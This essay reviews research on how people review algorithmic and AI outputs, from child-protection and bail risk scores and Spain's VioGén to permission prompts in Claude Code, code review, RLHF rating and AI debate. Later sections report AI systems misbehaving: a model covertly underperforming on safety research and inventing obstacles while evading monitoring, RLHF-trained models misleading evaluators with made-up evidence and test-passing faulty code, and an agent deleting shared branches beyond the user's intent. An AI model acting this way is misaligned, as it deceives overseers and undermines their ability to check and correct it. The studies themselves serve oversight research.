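### Three trials in child protection

The best evidence that a score can help people decide comes from a trial in a large Colorado county. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) followed 4,681 children whom callers reported between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers decided whether to investigate each family. For randomly selected households, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of entering foster care within two years. They recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

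The researchers judged the decisions by hospital records from across the state, which depend less on the agency than foster care placements or new reports do. Children in the comparison group averaged 0.17 hospital admissions with an injury. When teams had access to the score, the average was 21% lower. An earlier version of the paper put the reduction at 29%. The 21% figure is uncertain, since its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%.

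A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a just statistically significant change. Grimon and Mills had specified the six outcomes in advance, but not the index. All six fell, so together they are better evidence of some benefit than any one of them alone.

The teams achieved this without following the score. They investigated about 30% of children with or without access to it, and they did not investigate high-scoring children more often. They seem to have chosen better on other grounds. Investigators, who didn't see the scores, found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had access, compared with 6% when it didn't. Children the teams decided not to investigate also came to less harm afterwards, which suggests that the teams had become better at recognising who was safe.

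Grimon and Mills suggest that the tool helped by saving teams some of the effort of piecing together a family's past, which left them more time to think about the present. The tool summarised the family's history but took no account of the new allegation. In their meeting notes, teams with access to it wrote more often about custody, the other children in the home, and what was new or urgent. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the team expressed uncertainty in its notes or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

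It is less certain that the teams also did better than the score alone would have. Grimon and Mills compared the teams with a hypothetical rule of investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores, and made assumptions in the rule's favour. For instance, they assumed that children whom staff had investigated would be no worse off if they were not investigated under the rule. Teams with the score still had slightly better results across the range of assumptions that the researchers consider realistic, but the difference was not statistically significant.

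Following the tool alone would also have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children than staff investigated without it. The evidence that access to the score reduced racial inequality is weak, because only about 170 children in the trial were Black. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant reduction in inequalities in harm across several groups, but that result came from a software error.

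Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman tested a similar tool and found more modest effects. Grimon and Mills describe that test as a separate trial in a different agency, where discussions were slightly shorter and investigation rates changed somewhat. It appears to be the Douglas County trial, which produced the transcripts in which a score changed only two decisions. The pandemic disrupted the trial, and its design made effects on children hard to detect. It assigned access to the score by team and day, so a family in the comparison group could be reported again and get a team with the score. In their own trial, Grimon and Mills kept each household in its original group.

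The results of the two Colorado trials may be compatible. If a score mainly leads people to look at other facts, a transcript may never show anyone changing their mind because of it. But the transcripts are a reason to suspect that the true effect on injuries is smaller than 21%.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a third trial, which covered 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny, and some received a score along with the usual records. As intended, the score mainly affected children at the highest predicted risk, who received more services and went into foster care more often. Little changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence of wider racial disparities.

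Fewer later reports are a good sign, but they don't show whether a child is better off overall. Reports can fall because children in foster care have less opportunity to be mistreated at home, which is the purpose of removal. Injuries recorded by hospitals are a better test, although the injury results in the Colorado trial weren't accompanied by a detectable fall in new reports.

The studies divide as follows:

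| Study | Did people with a score do better than people without one? | Did people with a score do better than the score alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | Perhaps: more investigations led to services or a reopened case | Smaller racial gap; they also caught many scores that were too low |
| Cheng and colleagues | Unclear | Smaller racial gap, but lower accuracy on a poor measure |
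| Ben-Michael and colleagues | No detectable difference | Yes, for one judge |
| Grimon and Mills | Yes, with less harm to children | Probably, but the difference may be chance |
| Baron and colleagues | Yes, with more help for those at highest risk and fewer later reports | No direct test |

Only the Colorado trial offers evidence for both claims, and its evidence for the second is weak.

### What the successes have in common

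In the child welfare cases, staff had facts that did not come from the tool. Allegheny's screeners could hear the allegation and open the family's file, so they could still find the correct number when the tool wrongly counted something as zero. In Colorado, the agency and the developers deliberately limited the tool's information, and staff knew what it left out. Grimon and Mills argue that this made it easier to judge when to rely on the score. A reviewer who sees only the tool's output, or a summary prepared by the same faulty software, would lack this outside information.

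Staff also needed time to use those facts. Allegheny's screeners could look through the family's records before deciding, and made their own recommendation before they ran the tool. The Colorado finding about long discussions is consistent with this, but it doesn't prove that more time would help, because teams spend longer on difficult cases.

Discussion with colleagues may also help. In Allegheny, a caseworker and a supervisor reviewed each case, and staff often asked for advice over their cubicle walls. In Colorado, the team had to agree unanimously. Larger teams there achieved somewhat more equal results on some measures when using the score, but the researchers could not show that they prevented more harm. A group isn't essential, since the judge in Dane County succeeded without one.

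Many of Allegheny's screeners had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this may have mattered, because the screeners already knew how to interpret the raw records. The researchers ask whether people hired later would do as well. Nobody has answered that question, and it will get harder to answer as experienced staff leave.

None of these studies varied the conditions one at a time, so any of the conditions could be incidental. They are also not sufficient. The Douglas County teams met most of them, and the score still hardly ever changed a decision. The low-skill bail judges had the same reports as the high-skill ones but used them badly.

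## When do reviewers approve almost everything?

The median judge in Kentucky overruled the state's default bail recommendation almost two thirds of the time, but police in Spain reportedly accept their domestic violence risk score about 95% of the time. An explanation of how officials treat algorithms has to account for both results.

### The 95% figure from Spain

Spain's Interior Ministry launched the police system VioGén in July 2007. By January 2025, police had used it for more than 7.1 million assessments and had dealt with more than 831,500 women, according to the ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025).

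When a woman reports violence by a current or former partner, an officer usually fills in the form. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025) describes the version in use when its research ended in 2022, which had 35 risk indicators. A secret formula combines the answers into one of five levels, from "not appreciated" (no risk detected) to extreme. The level determines how the police protect her. At the lowest levels, officers discreetly check on her from time to time, and at the highest they give her an alarm button, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*.

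The rules let officers raise the risk level if they know of circumstances that the form doesn't cover, so the system depends on them for that information. It is uncertain how often they do this. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that they keep the automatic result in 95% of cases. But The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) notes that Eticas, which audits algorithms, had limited data, and AlgorithmWatch traces the figure to a study from 2014. The ministry has since replaced or amended its protocol several times, yet officials gave the same figure a decade after that study, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Either officers' behaviour has hardly changed or the officials were repeating an old number.

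According to audit findings in the AI Incident Database, officers raise the risk level even less often when they feel overworked. If that is right, officers sometimes accept the score for reasons unrelated to its quality.

Officers help produce the scores they accept. Two policewomen told Martínez Garay's team that almost every item on the form requires judgement, such as whether a man's jealousy is exaggerated or whether sex was forced. An officer who believes a woman is in danger can answer accordingly and then accept the result. This would count as agreement with the algorithm in the 95% figure, just as it does in Virginia's override log when a pretrial officer re-enters an answer.

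### Prisoners, jobseekers and faces in a crowd

Prison staff in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi, which estimates five kinds of risk, including violent reoffending. These estimates can influence whether a prisoner moves to an open regime or gets parole. The Spanish press reported in 2021 that staff departed from the tool's results in only 3.2% of cases.

Martínez Garay's team found that RisCanvi is fairly good at identifying prisoners with a low risk of violent reoffending but much weaker at identifying those with a high risk. Many prisoners it rates as high-risk do not reoffend violently, so approving nearly every high score is harder to defend than approving nearly every low one, which may be sensible. The team recommends relaxing prisoners' conditions when scores are low, but not automatically tightening them when scores are high. But when judges review these decisions, prosecutors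 tend to give medium and high scores a lot of weight without considering how often those scores are wrong.

Clerks in Polish job centres overrode the computer even less often. From 2014 to 2019, the centres used a computer-based interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reports that clerks could change the profile but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The Panoptykon Foundation, the digital rights group that published the study, attributed this to lack of time, fear of repercussions from superiors and a belief that the computer was objective. Poland abandoned the system after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system's legal basis.

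In London's police trials of live facial recognition, by contrast, officers rejected many of the system's matches but still trusted it too much. The system compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and alerted officers to possible matches. Green cites the trials as an example of government algorithms with notably high error rates. Fussey and Murray (2019), who observed six of the trials for an independent report, analysed 42 matches. Officers rejected 16 and judged 26 credible. Four of those 26 people were lost in the crowd. Officers stopped the other 22, of whom only eight were the person on the watchlist.

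The London officers rejected 38% of the matches, but 14 of the 22 people they stopped had been misidentified. In an override log, the 38% would look like vigorous review. If an algorithm is wrong often enough, a reviewer can override it far more often than Spain's police do and still defer to it too much.

### Who gets the blame?

One explanation for deference is that officials get more blame for mistakes they make against advice. Albright's study of Kentucky bail provides the best evidence, because a 2011 law there recommended against money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants without changing how their risk was rated. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

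In about 131,000 cases, Albright compared how decisions changed for defendants whose cases now came with a recommendation and for those whose cases didn't. Decisions without money bail rose by about 50% among low- and moderate-risk defendants relative to high-risk ones. Judges already had access to the rating, so the recommendation should have made no difference if they wanted only a forecast.

Part of that rise could have come from the rating itself, because the law also required judges to consider it and some had not been doing so. Albright estimated that judges had used the ratings in about 80% of cases before the law. Adjusting for the other 20% gives the 30% to 40% effect in borderline cases. As a further check, Albright looked at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges had little need of a rating to see that these people were low risk, but decisions without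 money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation starts from what a mistake costs the judge personally. In a simplified version of the model, a judge sets money bail if

*P*(misconduct) × *C*(misconduct) > *P*(detention) × *C*(detention).

The left side is the judge's expected loss from releasing someone without money bail, and the right side is the expected loss from demanding it. Suppose money bail has a 50% chance of keeping a defendant in jail, which would be a loss of 1 to the judge, so the expected loss from demanding it is 0.5. If released without it, the defendant has a 20% chance of getting into trouble, and the resulting criticism would be a loss of 4, so the expected loss from release is 0.8 and the judge demands money bail. If a recommendation to release halves the loss from criticism to 2, the expected loss from release falls to 0.4, and the judge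 releases the defendant even though the chance of trouble is still 20%.

A recommendation can also make a decision riskier for the official. Albright mentions a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail went on to kill. Critics objected partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

However, nobody measured how much blame Kentucky's judges expected. They may have followed the recommendation because it reflected the legislature's wishes, or because they had to give a reason for overriding it, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. Albright also summarises the result more cautiously, as consistent with a change in "the cost of certain decisions". The recommendation could plausibly have changed this partly by giving judges political cover, especially as some judges elsewhere have described seeking it.

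Following an algorithm doesn't always protect its users from blame. Green warns that human review lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility for an algorithm's harms onto its operators. In Spain, a court in 2020 held the Interior Ministry liable for inadequately protecting a woman who had reported her husband. The police risk tool VioGén had rated her risk as low, but the officers recorded it as "not appreciated" without enquiring further, according to del Pozo Pérez (2023). Departing from the score was only part of the failure, because the officers should have looked into the case even if the risk was low.

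### When advice becomes the default

Advice can have a similar effect without any public scandal. An official may treat the recommended action as the default and feel worse about a mistake made after departing from it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, work out how this extra loss would affect decisions if people dislike it. They suggest that it may arise because an organisation audits staff who depart from advice, or because staff judge outcomes against the advice and feel losses more strongly than equivalent gains.

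In their model, a judge chooses between a safe action, such as detention, and a risky one, such as release. Needless detention costs society *c*₁, and releasing someone who then causes harm costs *c*₂. The judge should release a defendant if the probability of harm is no higher than

*p* = *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂).

If *c*₁ is 1 and *c*₂ is 4, the limit is 20%. Suppose the algorithm recommends detention, and a judge who releases the person anyway and turns out to be wrong suffers a further personal loss of 5. The limit falls to 1/(1 + 4 + 5), or 10%, so the judge will detain someone with a 15% risk, although release would be better for society. A recommendation to release can cause the opposite mistake. If needless detention against that advice adds 1 to the judge's loss, the limit rises to 2/6, or about 33%, and the judge will release someone with a 25% risk.

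These percentages are the judge's own estimates after considering the algorithm's advice and any private information. The judge may therefore know that the advice is wrong for this defendant and follow it anyway. Training the judge to interpret the score would not help, because the judge has not misunderstood it.

McLaughlin and Spiess show that an algorithm can sometimes improve decisions by withholding its advice when it is unsure. The official loses a little information but no longer has to go against a recommendation. Their paper contains no data, so it doesn't establish how much real officials personally lose by going against a recommendation, or whether withholding advice would help them. Like Albright's model, the paper shows that an official can defer to an algorithm without believing it is right.

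### Do people take less care with a better tool?

Checking takes effort, and people have less reason to check a more accurate tool. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a reviewer who can either accept the tool's answer or spend a fixed amount of effort to find the right one. As the tool becomes more accurate, fewer cases are doubtful enough to be worth that effort, so accuracy after review can fall before it rises. The reviewer checks every answer from a useless tool but accepts some wrong answers from a fairly good one, and a perfect tool gives no wrong answers to accept.

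Dell'Acqua tested this on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged whether 44 job applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, so the right answers were known. Some recruiters worked alone, and others had an AI that was correct about 75%, 85% or almost 100% of the time. They knew how accurate their AI was, practised with feedback on the first 12 applications, and could earn a bonus for accuracy on the rest.

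Recruiters followed the better tools more often. Recruiters without AI spent an average of 20 seconds on each application, and those with the 75% tool spent about 10 seconds longer. Those with the 85% tool were only about a second and a half faster than those without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that a mediocre tool makes people work harder than it does that a good tool makes them careless.

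Recruiters with the 75% tool also made slightly more accurate decisions than those with the 85% tool, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. It was larger on a ten-point scale that factored in the recruiters' confidence, though only borderline significant.

The recruiters' main problem was that they approved too little. Those working alone were right about 72% of the time, and those with the tool that was 85% accurate were right about 74% of the time. The second group would have done 11 percentage points better by accepting everything the tool recommended. Even recruiters with the nearly perfect tool rejected roughly 15% of its advice. In Dell'Acqua's model, effort always leads to the right answer, but these recruiters often put in effort and got it wrong.

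### Advice that fits what people already believe

An official might also accept advice selectively, following it when it fits a stereotype and questioning it when it doesn't. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) call this "selective adherence" in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, which reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made hypothetical decisions about teachers after receiving a prediction from an algorithm or a human expert.

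In the first experiment, 605 participants did not rely more on the algorithm than on the expert despite warning signs from other sources. The second, with 904 participants, repeated that result and also varied whether the advice matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group. People were more likely to follow advice that matched the stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert.

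The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no greater reliance on the algorithm, but also no selective adherence. It took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused many parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That may be true, but the experiment had no comparison group from before the scandal. The evidence for selective adherence therefore comes from one experiment with members of the public, and the larger third experiment, with officials, didn't reproduce it.

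The results also suggest that deference to algorithms may often be ordinary deference to advice. The studies of Spanish police and Polish clerks can't rule this out, because they didn't include a group that received the same recommendations from a human expert.

### The same motive can produce both

Officials who override a recommendation and officials who accept one may both be protecting themselves. The Virginia pretrial officer who recommends against release in rape cases, whatever the tool advises, doesn't want the pretrial office to be blamed for another rape. A Polish clerk who feared a superior's reaction had a reason never to change a profile. Neither choice requires an opinion about whether the output is right, though an observer would say that the officer distrusts the algorithm and the clerk trusts it too much.

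Before Kentucky's 2011 law, only 32% of defendants avoided money bail, although 90% were low or moderate risk. Judges risked more blame for releasing someone than for detaining them. The law's recommendation of leniency reduced that risk, so judges were lenient more often, but they still overruled the recommendation in most cases. Fear of blame can explain both the increase in leniency and the continued resistance.

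Spanish police face a different balance of incentives. Fear of blame alone would lead them to raise scores often, since nobody is likely to criticise an officer for giving a woman too much protection. But a higher score means more work for the police, and an officer who leaves a low score unchanged can blame the algorithm if something goes wrong. These incentives would explain why overworked officers raise fewer scores, although no study has tested this explanation directly.

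Self-protection doesn't fully explain reviewers' decisions. The bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied overrode recommendations to detain far more often than recommendations to release. Judges who cared only about blame would have done the opposite. Some of them presumably thought that the algorithm recommended detention too often, or gave liberty more weight than the algorithm did. Dell'Acqua's recruiters also followed more accurate tools more often. But they knew how accurate their tool was, got feedback and earned more for being right. A police officer or job centre clerk seldom has any of these advantages.

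One way to separate the effect of incentives from that of judgement is to change the consequences officials face for their decisions while keeping the algorithm's output the same. Kentucky's law did roughly that, and officials' decisions changed.

### When is 95% agreement right?

Officials may also approve almost everything because almost everything deserves approval. This is a serious possibility in Spain. Martínez Garay describes a study by researchers connected with the ministry that followed 7,147 new reports of violence for ten months. Its published rates imply the following results for every 100 women:

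| VioGén level | New violence reported | No new violence reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, high or extreme | 11 | 56 | 67 |
| Low or "not appreciated" | 3 | 30 | 33 |

The tool seems to have scored 56 of the 100 women too high and three too low. The ministry accepts many scores that are too high in order to miss fewer women in danger, and the rules provide only for raising scores. An officer with perfect foresight would therefore have raised three scores and accepted the other 97, which is slightly more agreement than the actual 95%.

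Changing 5% of the scores could also be useless. If officers raised five of the 33 lower scores at random, they would usually miss all three women who went on to report new violence. The agreement rate would be 95% whether or not the changes helped. Approval rates for AI agents' requests likewise don't show whether reviewers rejected the right ones.

Many women don't report new violence, so more than the table's three scores may have needed raising. The police had also protected many of the women with higher scores, which may be why some of the 56 were safe. The same study found new violence in 13.6% of cases with police protection, compared with 38.7% of 194 cases where protection had stopped. The police had reopened those 194 cases after a new complaint, so the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of protection.

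People who argue that officers should intervene more most often cite killings. The Star reports that since 2007, at least 247 women have been killed by a current or former partner after a VioGén assessment. A judicial review of 98 of the killings found that 55 of the women had been rated negligible or low risk. These are terrible failures, but 247 is only about 3 in every 10,000 women in the system. Martínez Garay's team warns that any attempt to predict such rare events will produce many false alarms. Since 2019, the form has included a separate scale for lethal violence, which automatically raises some low scores. To judge the officers, we would need to know how often they had information that should have led them to raise the score themselves.

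For each case, researchers would need at least the automatic level, the level the officer recorded, and what happened to the woman. These would not be enough by themselves, because if an officer correctly raises a score and the extra protection prevents an attack, the case will look like a false alarm in the records. Researchers could avoid this problem if cases were assigned to officers at random, as they were to the bail judges. They could then compare later violence among similar women whose officers raised scores more or less often, taking account of the cost of the extra protection.

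Outsiders can't do any of this with the data Spain has released. The first sample the ministry gave Martínez Garay's team had no information on new violence, and the second had only a rough indicator that counted about twice as many cases of violent reoffending as there were. Eticas (2024) says it offered the ministry a free, confidential internal audit, but the audit never took place. Catalonia publishes anonymised data on RisCanvi, so secrecy is avoidable.

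A simpler test would show whether officers notice errors. The software fault in Allegheny County allowed researchers to compare how screeners treated right and wrong scores. A police force could make the same comparison in training, using invented cases and a few deliberately wrong scores. Officers who accept 95% of scores because the tool is good should still raise most of the scores that are plainly too low.

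## How well do people review more capable AI systems?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test much like the one Spain's police could run, but on people who supervise an AI agent. Claude Code writes and edits software, and in its manual setting it asks the user for permission before running a command. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to use it in a practice environment. Once per session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused permission.

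Approving such requests is one of four reviewing jobs that capable AI systems have created. People also read code that an AI has written, rate answers that developers then use to train models, and judge hard questions with help from AI critics or debates between AI systems. Gaube and colleagues point out that catching errors depends partly on how easy they are to detect. This varies widely between the four jobs.

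People have a lot of AI work to review. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, and people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) says Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. That figure measures how often people are involved, not how many mistakes they catch, and a person who steers an agent at the start may never check its output.

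### Approving an agent's actions one at a time

Permission requests usually reach users in the middle of other work. The user sees a command and accepts or rejects it. They catch an error when they reject a command that would do serious damage or go beyond what they asked for. In an example from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a project). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have wanted to remove only those on their own machine. The command was valid, and whether it was a mistake depended on what the user had meant.

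That should give the user an advantage, because an automated check has to infer the user's wishes from the conversation. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its own check had let through and found that the check had usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, compared with 93% in its earlier account, but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole task. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people click without reading. The approval rate alone can't establish that, as with the Spanish police. The higher rejection rate for plans doesn't establish it either, because a plan contains more for a user to disagree with. The planted commands are better evidence because the right answer was always to refuse.

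Testers also got worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, an AI classifier that reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline in longer sessions. The testers refused only six commands that the check would have allowed, so combining the two would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943.

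Anthropic sells the product and published the study to justify replacing manual approval with the automated check. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. But they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, and subtler ones would probably be harder to spot.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so we can't calculate whether their review did more good than harm. As a rough estimate, suppose 10 in every 10,000 commands are dangerous and reviewers reject 3% of all requests, as ordinary users do. A reviewer with the testers' catch rate would stop one or two of the dangerous commands and reject nearly 300 harmless ones. If all those rejections were mistakes, the review would be worthwhile only if a dangerous command did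 at least 220 times as much harm as a needless rejection. That could easily be the case, since a rejection usually causes only a brief delay, while a company can lose its records if a command deletes a database.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own setting, so some of the gap may come from differences in who used each setting and for what. An AI model graded the harm, so the rates may also contain errors.

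Many commands run without anyone reviewing them. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that approve some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. In August, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

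### Stepping in when something looks wrong

People who don't approve each step can still watch the agent and interrupt it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records of Claude Code sessions to study how supervision changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

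Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving every action to stepping in when something goes wrong, but The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The figures are compatible with both views. The users also may not have changed much, since someone who completes 750 sessions within a few months is an unusually heavy user and may have supervised the agent this way from the start.

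Users don't always interrupt an agent because they have caught an error. When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for interruptions, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in only about a third of cases. In another 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they already had enough help. The records also don't show how many errors users failed to notice.

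Interrupting an agent is less useful if the damage is already permanent. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its programming interface are irreversible, so a late intervention may often be good enough. However, people were involved in 67% of the actions on complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest ones.

### Reading code that an AI wrote

When an AI agent finishes a programming task, the developer usually sees the lines it added and removed, perhaps with a summary and the results of automatic tests. Catching an error means finding a fault before the code is used. For example, the program might be unable to handle some situation, or a feature might not do what the developer wanted.

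For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise agents. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent at work, probably because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. They put more effort into setting limits beforehand, agreeing on a plan with the agent and reviewing the code afterwards.

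Some developers are very thorough. One reads and approves every line, because colleagues may need to know exactly how the code works. Others assume that the agent followed the agreed plan, skim for anything odd, or accept code that passes its tests because test results are quicker to read than code. When the technology is unfamiliar, some trust the agent. One developer released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said of the review that every line "looked legit". Reading every line is a much weaker check when the reader is new to the language.

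Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, which seems fair. The developers had to read large amounts of code they hadn't written. When they asked the agent to fix one fault, they also had to recheck the rest of the code in case the agent had changed something else. But the interviews can't show whether the shortcuts work, because nobody counted the errors the developers missed.

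The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and agents have since worked for longer without stopping. Anthropic reports that the longest turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Reviewers may now have more to read when an agent finishes, and may know less about how it reached its result.

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes an experiment on human approval in social science. Three experts graded 280 AI-run research projects without knowing which setup had produced each one. According to the paper's subtitle, human oversight makes such research "reliable". However, a project counts as a failure only if a serious defect remains in work that was ready to go forward, and stopping a flawed project counts as a success. A reviewer who stopped every project by claiming it was flawed would therefore have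 no failures.

Reviewers can also fail to notice that a model could have done better work. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities research. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, but OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed the behaviour. A reviewer who saw only one poor result would find it hard to tell whether the model could have done better. OpenAI could measure the gap because it had comparable tasks under both descriptions.

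### Rating the answers a model learns from

Developers also use human judgements to train models. A rater reads a question and either marks an answer as right or wrong or picks the better of two answers. Developers train a second model to predict these ratings, then train the main model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An error that raters miss can do lasting damage, because training makes the model more likely to produce whatever raters approve.

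In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes the rater's job harder. One small language model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to check each answer against the passage. Another small model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to check each program and could run their own tests. Both groups judged output from before and after training without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct verdicts.

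After training, the evaluators approved more of the output, although it was barely more correct. Among questions and problems that the models got wrong both before and after training, the evaluators caught far fewer errors afterwards:

| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs caught before training | Wrong outputs caught after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, trained on ratings of similar arguments | 59% | 35% |
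| Questions, trained on general user preferences | 53% | 30% |
| Programs, trained on two simple tests | 70% | 52% |

In the first of these experiments, the evaluators misjudged 58.5% of all the answers after training. They had only two options, so random guessing would have been wrong only about 50% of the time.

The evaluators put no less effort into checking the trained model's work. They used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on its programs than on the untrained model's. The trained model supported its wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing evidence, some of it made up. Its wrong programs were harder to read and could pass all the tests that an evaluator wrote, which is worrying for developers who accept code because it passes its tests.

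The training signal seems to have caused this. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct answers instead, the models' errors misled the evaluators far less often.

The size of the effect may differ for current models, which are much larger, and for reviewers who have more than a few minutes. The programming experiment also trained the model by rewarding programs that passed two simple tests, without using human ratings. Wen and colleagues chose these tests because their evaluators tended to write similar ones.

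Human raters may also have less to add once an AI can do the rating. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compares people with an AI model at checking whether statements are factually correct. The model was more accurate than the human raters when its confidence was high, which was most of the time, and less accurate when its confidence was low. A rater who checks a random sample will therefore mostly see statements on which the model is more accurate.

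Rating is also dull. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students. Although each tutor was required to give feedback on only five or more conversations a week, the tutors found the task repetitive and couldn't tell whether their feedback made any difference. For most of the period it made none, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality first, and the assistant's developers used it only once.

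*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which experts had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Neither study measured how many errors the reviewers caught, but both give reasons why a conscientious person might stop checking.

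### Judging with help from AI critics and debates

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people judge work they could not judge unaided. One method gives the reviewer an AI critic that lists possible faults, and the reviewer catches errors by recognising which faults are real. In another method, debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and the person has to choose the right one despite a persuasive case for the other. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, which is wrong about half the time.

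*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises earlier research in which AI critics helped people find flaws in summaries and in AI-written code, though the critics sometimes reported problems that did not exist. In a more recent controlled study, *ExCritique* (2026), an interactive tool helped people identify more faulty AI explanations than a simpler tool did. This result is encouraging, but finding more faults helps reviewers only if most of those faults are real.

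The best-known success for debate comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Judges answered questions about science fiction stories that the AI debaters could read but they couldn't. People got 60% of the questions right without help, 78% with a single adviser and 88% with a debate. That is close to the 89% people scored in earlier research when they could read the text.

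Khan and colleagues also made the AI systems more persuasive and tested them on an AI judge. The judge became more accurate when the systems debated and less accurate when a single system advised it. This supports the main argument for debate, that a false claim is harder to defend when an equally able opponent can attack it.

However, the judges had an unusual advantage, because software marked whether each of the debaters' quotations from the story was genuine. In many real disputes, a judge can't check the evidence so quickly. Later results were more mixed, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate didn't consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly.

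Two newer experiments tested people who might already have the wrong idea. In Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on the subject and half were sceptical of them. Carro and colleagues used claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, with a stronger AI model as adviser and debater. Each person judged only one claim. Both experiments recorded people's answers before and after they received help:

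| Study | Accuracy with a single adviser | Accuracy with a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% unaided, 78% with help | 60% unaided, 88% with help |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61% before, 60% after | 63% before, 70% after |
| Carro and colleagues | 51% before, 49% after | 41% before, 58% after |

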